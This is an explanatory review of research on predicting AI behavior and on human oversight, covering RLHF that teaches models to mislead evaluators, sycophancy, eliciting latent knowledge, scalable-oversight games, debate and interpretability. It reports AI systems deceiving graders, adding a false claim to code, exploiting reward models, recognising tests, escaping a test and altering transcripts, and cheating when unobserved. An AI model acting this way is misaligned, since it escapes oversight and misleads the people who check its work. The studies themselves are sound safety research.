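Once an AI system has answered, the user has to decide whether to believe it. Knowing the system's overall accuracy isn't enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a system is right 75% of the time, a user who gives every answer a 75% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which answers to check.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a question and a language model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Users normally don't see these probabilities.

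One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would pick the right answer in half of these pairs.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, multiple choice** | 75% | 59% |
| **PaLM 2, multiple choice** | 75% | 60% |
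| **GPT-4o, trivia** | 78% | 59% |

The participants were therefore only slightly better than chance. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The questions were difficult for the participants, and the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so people may do better in their own field.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" for doubtful answers, by selecting the responses in which the two happened to match. People's calibration and ability to spot errors both improved. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because they usually lacked the knowledge to find a better answer even if they had reason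 to doubt the model's.

Even a user who could see a model's internal confidence would miss many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reports that confidence measures usually score between 70 and 85% on this test for realistic factual questions. In one illustration, reducing the share of wrong answers from 25% to 5% required discarding more than half of the right ones.

### Explanations

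An AI system's explanation of one answer should help people predict its other answers if it reveals the rule the system is using. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a modified version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

After people saw the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They did well when the new question differed only slightly from the original, such as by replacing "all" with "some". When it changed an assumption behind the original, they did worse than a coin flip, with 36% correct before seeing the explanation and 40% after.

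Participants' written comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question. In other cases, people relied on a convincing detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant used that comparison to predict what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

AI predictors seem to benefit more from explanations than people do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, make and explain decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted what each would decide if one or two facts about the patient changed. The explanations closed between 11 and 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect prediction. (Improving from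 70 to 80%, for example, closes a third of the gap.) These questions differ from Hong and Roth's, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI systems use explanations better.

The models' explanations also contained some information that other models lacked. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation by another model that had made the same decision, the share of the gap closed was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller. But between 5 and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, even though its stated principle implied that it would stay on course.

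People can predict an algorithm's behavior very well if they know its goal. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants who were completely right about an algorithm's goal predicted its behavior with 97.5% accuracy. Most participants were not completely right, so the main difficulty was working out the goal rather than using it to make predictions. A plausible but incorrect explanation could make the goal harder to work out, because people may stop looking once they have one.

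### Expecting AI to choose as a person would

When a choice has no right answer, such as how much risk to take or how much to give to charity, people seem to predict what an AI system will do by starting from what they would do themselves. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid people to predict GPT-4o's choices on behalf of a user in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices.

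Suppose people would invest $40 on average and the AI system would invest $70. The formula in the study describes a person's prediction as

ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (AI's choice − average human choice),

where ρ measures how far people project their own taste onto the system, and r how much of its real difference from people they recognize. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.3, somebody who would invest $60 predicts $59, and somebody who would invest $20 predicts $39. Both think the system is more like them than it is.

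People with more experience of AI were no more accurate at predicting it. Participants in a parallel experiment projected their own choices onto other people to a similar extent, but predicted people more accurately than participants predicted AI, presumably because other people are more similar to them.

He and colleagues show that these mistakes can make a better AI system worse for its users. Suppose the harm from a choice is the square of its distance from what the user wants, and the system is off by 8. The harm is 64, but a user who recognizes only half of the difference expects 4² = 16. If deciding alone is as bad as a harm of 10, the user decides alone. If the system then improves and is off by only 6, the user expects a harm of 3² = 9, hands over the decision and suffers a harm of 36 instead of 10.

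In strategic games, people may instead expect AI to be more rational than they are. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game, in which the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. In groups of three, they chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Three students chose 0, the answer for perfectly rational players, against other students, and eleven chose it against the AI systems.

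Six of the eleven explained that the AI systems would be able to reason their way to 0. Four others expected everyone to cooperate by choosing 0 and sharing the prize. That is a strange expectation, because the prize is fixed and cooperating can't increase it.

Both expectations were wrong, since each chatbot chose 50. The students who chose 0 still won, because with two players at 50 the target was about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won. Some of the shift may also have come from practice, because the students always played other people first. In the three sessions where the comparable game against people came late, the difference in average choices shrank to about 4 and could have been due to chance.

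These chatbot experiments all used GPT-4o or older models, and the guessing game used GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Newer models make different mistakes and may choose differently. He et al. expect people's tendency to project their own tastes to last longer than the other errors. If people with different tastes each expect the same system to share theirs, most of them must be wrong, however good the system is.

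### Asking the AI about itself

An alternative is to ask the system what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that the answers contain little information about the particular model that gives them. The study covered 12 models and nine tests of behavior, such as cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. One test measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The model then had to predict these rates. The table shows how well different predictions tracked where a model's rates were high or low, averaged over models and tests.

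| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| **Its account of itself, from a description of the situation** | 0.04 |
| **Its account of itself, after seeing its results in other situations** | 0.19 |
| **Its account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions** | 0.24 |
| **Its account of AI agents in general, after seeing the questions** | 0.28 |
| **Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the questions** | 0.35 |
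| **Other models' measured behavior** | 0.53 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behavior at least as well as asking it about itself, and averaging what other models said about themselves worked better. If models had special knowledge of themselves, their own accounts should have been the best guide. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the models have learned how AI assistants usually behave, perhaps from text about such assistants, and describe that. Accounts from the most advanced models were not detectably better.

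The one difference the word "you" made was that models reported lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description to go on. Llama 3.3 wrongly predicted that it would never give in to an objecting user in any subject.

Other models' behavior predicts a model's behavior well only where models behave alike. It correlated at 0.83 with which subjects were hard for a model, but at −0.09 with where a model broke policy in one test of AI agents. On that test, the model's own account, given after it saw the questions, correlated at only 0.11. Both methods therefore failed where people would particularly want to know how one agent differs from the rest.

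These results may be compatible with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations are the most informative, because the two studies tested different kinds of prediction. In Mayne and colleagues' study, a model explained a decision it had just made, and predictors used the explanation to predict its behavior in nearly identical cases. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates over many situations. They think a model may have some access to what produces a single answer, but that nothing inside it represents how often it behaves in a certain way overall.

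Models also predict their own success poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

In a second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row and could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that it would succeed at half of them. Accepting a contract makes money on average only if the chance of success is above one half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of that chance, but the estimates were too high. After some failures, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5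 declined more contracts and earned more. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

Getting further into a task didn't reliably improve the models' estimates either. On longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates, so users will probably get a more realistic assessment by asking what is wrong with the work than by asking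 whether it is good.

### Predicting an AI from what it believes

More capable models can be easier to predict in one respect, because their decisions are more consistent with each other. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 patients who might have chronic kidney disease. The models had to estimate how likely the disease was and make decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at certain odds. The researchers did the same for games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf, and for forecasts of social-science experiments.

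They then tested whether a single number could account for all the answers about a patient. This number, z, lies between 0 and 1 and represents how strongly the model believes that the patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z),

where b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The constants a and b can differ between questions, since a bet at long odds calls for less certainty than a bet at even odds. After estimating the constants from other patients, the researchers inferred z for a new patient from the model's probability judgments and used it to predict its decisions, or the other way round.

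For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions depended more on the wording. For example, a weaker model might require a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs. Wording had almost no effect on the decisions of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

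Inferring the belief doesn't necessarily take many questions. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This works much better than asking a model about its own habits, probably because the question is about the patient. A doctor who wants to know whether an AI system would recommend a test may therefore do better to ask how likely the disease is than what the system usually recommends.

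However, the same model can give different probabilities for the same case. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, roughly half of the variation in the models' stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they followed. Predictions of a model's decision were usually better when they used a probability from the same line of reasoning as the decision.

The predictor in these tests was a statistical program fitted to thousands of the model's earlier answers, so the results don't show that people could do as well. They also cover only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, not the long tasks on which agents misjudge their own chances of success. Vinge's principle doesn't rule out such predictions, because the observer takes the belief from the AI's answers and doesn't have to diagnose the patient independently. But the observer then depends on those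 answers, and if the AI misreported its beliefs, its decisions could be much harder to predict.

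## What goes wrong with human oversight when the AI models the overseer better?

Companies often train AI systems on human approval, which rewards a system for doing what its overseer believes is good. The overseer is the person or system that checks the work and can correct or stop it. Unless the overseer can always tell good work from bad, the system can earn approval not only by working well but also by learning what the overseer will accept.

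In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a system's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then adjusts the system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a model of the overseers. If the reward model stays fixed while the system learns, the system has the same advantage as the program that learned to beat KataGo.

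Suppose a system writes payroll programs, and the overseer has ten minutes to check each one. She can run it on an ordinary month, but she has no time to check rare tax cases, so she judges that part by how thorough it looks. She approves the program if the ordinary month is right and the rest looks right. If the two parts are independent, the results might be:

| | Ordinary month is right | Rare cases are right | Rare cases look right | Approved | Entirely right |
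|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 90% | 50% | 60% | 54% | 45% |
| **After learning to do better work** | 90% | 70% | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| **After learning what convinces her** | 90% | 50% | 90% | 81% | 45% |

Training the system on the overseer's approval favors learning what convinces her, even though its programs are no better than before. The system still has to get the ordinary month right, because she checks that month.

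A system could mislead its overseer without intending to. Training reinforces whatever earned approval, so the system could pick up the habit of adding reassuring comments to its code. People forecast AI behavior poorly, so the overseer may not know which part of the work to distrust.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in two small language models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, which evaluators had three minutes to judge. The other wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to judge and could test themselves. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, who earned more money for correct judgments.

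For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests available.

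| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, judgments of similar arguments** | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Questions, Chatbot Arena votes** | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programs, two simple tests** | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so they hadn't become careless.

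After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some written afterward passed all of the evaluators' tests and were harder to read. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong.

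When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not training in general. A method that reads a model's internal activity had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

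Both models are tiny by current standards, and evaluators with more than ten minutes might have caught more errors. But more capable systems produce work that takes longer to check.

### Agreeing with the user

Telling people what they already believe is an easy way to win their approval, and researchers call this sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

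Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a small bias in people's ratings into a large change in behavior. In an idealized version of RLHF,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose a user says something false, and the model agrees half the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, the model will agree 73% of the time when β is 1 and 88% when β is 2. A model that is sure of the facts changes much less. If it agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would agree about 3% or 7% of the time afterward.

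The same formula reduces sycophancy if corrections score higher. To find out which case is more common, the researchers took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several responses and picked the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

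Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. But somebody has to know which claims are false, so the penalty helps least where overseers can't judge the answer.

People's ratings may be less to blame than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to examine three large collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

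The preference for agreeable answers also depended on who was rating and how. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study differences in values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

Information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one with a different person. Personal details of any kind may simply make the models more accommodating, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results don't show that the models worked out what this particular user wanted to hear.

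### Reporting the truth or what the overseer would believe

An overseer could try asking the system about whatever she can't check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why it is difficult to train a system to answer such questions honestly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would look equally good if the plan let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

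To predict the video correctly in such a case, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore want to train an extra component, the reporter, to use this internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, finds the answer in the system's model of the world and puts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would conclude.

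| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The diamond stays in place** | Yes | Yes |
| **A thief takes it in full view** | No | No |
| **A thief covers the camera clumsily and takes it** | No | No |
| **A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly** | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three cases, so training could produce either reporter. If they mislabel some of them, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

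Christiano and colleagues consider several solutions and look for a conceivable case in which each would fail. In one solution, a person runs the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would fail some of these tests. But a reporter that works out the best conclusion anyone could reach using human concepts would pass them all and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

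AI assistants could teach people the physics they lack. But finding useful patterns through training may take much less effort than explaining them, so people might never catch up without unreasonable effort. People could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing they would recognize as a diamond.

Another approach is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so this penalty might favor the direct translator. But if the system's model of the world is large and unlike ours, translating it could be more complicated than imitating a person. A penalty for slow computation may fail for a similar reason.

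Overseers could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. They should be suspicious if it reports tampering when the tampering is visible but reports none in an almost identical case where it isn't. A more elaborate reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, though the researchers think some check of this kind might still work.

These objections mean that none of the solutions is guaranteed to work, but training on easy questions might still produce honest answers to hard ones in practice. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%. Testing a reporter before relying on it may not show whether it is honest, since models can sometimes detect a test.

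### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They treat oversight as a game and use the Elo formula from chess:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − W)/400)),

where S is the system's rating and W the overseer's. An overseer 400 points behind has a chance of 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%.

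But overseeing and evading oversight are different skills, so a model with a general rating 400 points higher may not be 400 points better at evasion. The researchers therefore had language models play both roles in four games, rated each model separately in each role, and compared these ratings with its general rating.

| Game | The overseer's task | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success 400 points behind |
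|---|---|---|---|
| **Mafia** | Find the killer hidden among the players | Both roles improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| **Debate** | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| **Backdoor Code** | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both roles improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improved, escaping AIs barely did | 9.4% |

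These estimates allow for a chain in which each overseer checks a slightly more capable system, which then oversees the next one. Every step has to succeed, and a chain helps only if the game already favors the overseer. If neither role has an advantage and both improve at the same rate, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps gives a 24% chance at each step, or about 6% overall, compared with 9% for a single step. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point head start, the chance of success is 50% with one step and 58% with two.

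The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time.

In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better because more of their hidden flaws worked, although the working flaws were no harder to spot. These attackers were better programmers but apparently no better at predicting what the overseer would miss, so the study is stronger evidence about differences in capability than about differences in modeling.

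The general ratings also came from Chatbot Arena, so they partly measure how well a model pleases people. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that playing an escaping AI in a story is very different from escaping.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which would be good news for oversight. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the questions never got harder, so the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers.

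A judge who already knows what the AI believes may also be biased towards agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues tested this with difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, and its initial answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people questioned the AI and then gave their own answers, which were right 71% of the time. They would have done better by accepting the AI's initial answer every time. Half had first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the AI's initial answer was wrong but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

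In the second study, 106 people read the AI's answer and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They ended up more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. They probably noticed evidence that supported the AI's answer and took it as confirmation. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers and were about as accurate (73%, compared with 73 to 74%). Two of the ten outscored all 106 participants, but the group is too small to show much about the typical effect of seeing the answer first.

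*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces debate with a structured discussion. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the specific point their disagreement depends on, and either can change its mind. The researchers tested this on about 620 expert-level questions that one adviser had answered correctly and the other incorrectly, with much weaker models as judges.

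| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| **No advice** | 19.6% |
| **A debate** | 49.2% |
| **Each adviser's separate argument** | 57.0% |
| **A structured discussion** | 62.1% |

The discussion helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did slightly better with debates. Even so, a judge who knew which adviser in each pair was better, and always followed that one, would have been right 64.6% of the time.

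The judge contributed little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, then, the judge almost always accepted it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. If both had instead learned from training what a judge will accept, they could agree on an answer it would accept, and the judge would have no disagreement to examine.

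## How can overseers narrow the gap?

Overseers can copy an AI system, rerun it on the same case with one detail changed, pause it halfway, and inspect its internal calculations, none of which they can do to a person. For example, an overseer who doubts a payroll program the system wrote could have it write the program twenty times, mention in only some of the runs that an expert will check the rare tax cases, and compare the results. A human programmer couldn't be tested this way because they would remember the earlier requests.

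Overseers lose these advantages if nobody keeps the system available. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't ask the main model new questions, and that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts one team evaluated.

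### Reading and predicting

Observers usually predict an AI system's behavior by extrapolating from what it has done before, but they can also read its internal activity to find out what information it is using now. A language model turns each word it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry the intermediate results of its calculations. In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, two models of the world fitted the system's record equally well but implied different treatments for new patients. Reading the system's internal activity might show which model it had learned before it treated any new patients.

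Reading a system's activations doesn't by itself tell an overseer what the system will do. If the activations show that the system suspects it is being tested, the overseer still has to work out how it would behave without that suspicion.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information in the original activation.

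In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a line showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the translations of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, converted the difference between the two versions back into activations, and added it to the model's own. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, which suggests that the translation had captured something the model was using. However, the effect depended on small details of the prompt.

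### How accurate the readings are

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, used to focus mainly on fully explaining a model's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team reports that this has proved difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving manageable. Anthropic now uses monitors that draw on such tools, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. The team also sees its work as more urgent, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move towards practical uses, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

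Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates why mechanisms are hard to identify. Researchers break a model's activity into components called features, which often seem to stand for a recognizable idea. When they asked a model the color of grass, two features that both seemed to mean "green" were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other, which turned out to be about the codes that web pages use for green, had no effect. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the influential feature in each of ten groups of features that seemed alike. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual feature descriptions and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each one affected.

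In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early evidence that networks mix unrelated ideas together, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Even if they can, overseers would still have to explain how those neurons combine to produce a decision.

The translations are easier to use than features but often wrong. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. But a false description can help with reconstruction, and training doesn't penalize falsehood. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% about particular people or things and 24% about details. An overseer can catch these errors by checking the text. Mistaken claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch, so the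 researchers trust themes that recur over several neighboring words and try to confirm them by other methods.

Even so, the translations have revealed things that the models' own words did not. Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro, a programming shortcut, in a task that forbade macros, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The translations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

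In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave an AI auditor a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. The auditor had to find the motive behind this behavior. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

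In those attempts, the auditor couldn't see the training data. When it could search the early training documents, including those that had planted the motive, it did well using search alone. It did worse when it could also search the later training data, because it expected to find the cause there and spent most of its time searching that data instead of the early documents.

Another limit is that the translator writes several hundred words about each activation, which makes it impractical to use on every word of a long transcript. An overseer has to choose which activations to translate, and can miss what matters. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the researchers sampled 50 points from each response. The translations showed suspicion of being tested less often than the model's own writing did, because the sample usually missed the short passage where the model voiced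 it.

Reading also works best when there is something distinctive to find, which may be why it detected the deliberately sabotaged programs but not the misleading ones in Wen and colleagues' experiments. If developers reward a system for looking harmless to a monitor, the system can learn about that monitor as it would about any other fixed overseer.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Running a copy of an agent can reveal what it will do even if nobody understands why. Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can pay to learn the other's choice in advance and then best-responds to it. Suppose that, in the trust game with Alice and Bob, Bob acts through a program and Alice can simulate it for $1,000 before deciding whether to lend it the money:

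| | Bob's program cooperates | Bob's program keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice walks out** | both get $0 | both get $0 |
| **Alice trusts** | both gain $20,000 | Alice loses $100,000, Bob gains $100,000 |
| **Alice simulates, then decides** | Alice gains $19,000, Bob gains $20,000 | Alice loses $1,000, Bob gets $0 |

Without simulation, Bob would keep the money, so Alice walks out and neither gains anything. With simulation, Alice can't simply trust Bob every time, because he would then cheat. But if he never cheated, she would be wasting her $1,000. In the equilibrium where they do business, each choice has to leave the other indifferent:

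- Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bob cheats, so it is worth exactly its cost if he cheats with probability 1,000/100,000, or 1%.
- Cheating earns Bob $100,000 whenever Alice trusts him without simulating, so it is worth the same as cooperating if she does that 20% of the time. She simulates the other 80%.

Alice then averages $18,800 and Bob $20,000, so both are much better off than if she couldn't simulate him. Cheaper simulation makes Bob cheat less but doesn't change how often Alice simulates him. If the cost falls to $500, he cheats half as often and she still simulates him 80% of the time.

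The arrangement fails if simulation costs more than about $16,700, because Alice then does better by walking out. Even when simulation is cheap, walking out remains an equilibrium, since Alice gains nothing by paying to check a program that is certain to cheat. The arrangement also fails if the program makes random choices that the simulation can't reproduce, as Bob's robot did in the earlier version of this game.

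An AI system that can tell when it is in a simulation creates a further problem. Suppose Bob's program recognizes a simulation with probability w and cheats whenever it doesn't recognize one. If Alice simulates it every time, she will wrongly trust it with probability w, so cheating earns Bob $100,000 × w on average. When w is above 20%, that is more than the $20,000 he would earn by cooperating, so even checking every time won't deter him.

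Current models seem to recognize some tests. According to Anthropic, translations of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it suspected a test in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a set of standard programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. Because the method can miss suspicions or report false ones, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using such figures to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested. An overseer could still use them to discard simulations that a system probably recognized, or to make the tests more realistic. When the researchers rewrote their prompts to look more like real requests, signs of suspicion tended to fall.

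Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it, as in the earlier game where foresight halved the simulator's payoff. This happens because the simulator, as Kovařík and colleagues assume, always best-responds to what it sees. If it could commit to playing "down" regardless of what it saw, the other player would return to playing "left" and the simulator would again receive 2. An overseer may likewise do better by following a fixed rule, such as withdrawing any system that cheats in a simulation, than by deciding each time whether the system is too useful to withdraw.

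### Building systems that know little about people

People could narrow the gap by building AI systems that know less about them, rather than by learning more about the AI. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) propose more research on this approach. They imagine an AI system that designs a city's transit network and argues convincingly for its design. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good is probably good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the system has learned what convinces them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests instead of the material.

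Suppose the overseer approves every good design and also any bad design that looks good:

| System | Designs that are good | Bad designs that look good | Approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models people** | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| **Doesn't model people, equally skilled** | 50% | 10% | 91% |
| **Doesn't model people, often misunderstands the task** | 10% | 10% | 53% |

The second system makes the overseer's approval much more informative. The third system is no better at fooling her than the second, but it produces so few good designs that nearly half of those she approves are bad. With these numbers, using a system that doesn't model people increases the share of approved designs that are good only if at least one in seven of its designs is good.

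A system that knows nothing about people can still end up fooling them, because overseers who keep adjusting it until its designs look right also select for mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in a system that models people, since it acts only when people inspect and correct the system. A system that models people can take their approval into account in every design it considers. They also argue that ignorance of people would limit the damage from a programming error, because a faulty system would be worse at manipulating its overseers or hiding what it was doing.

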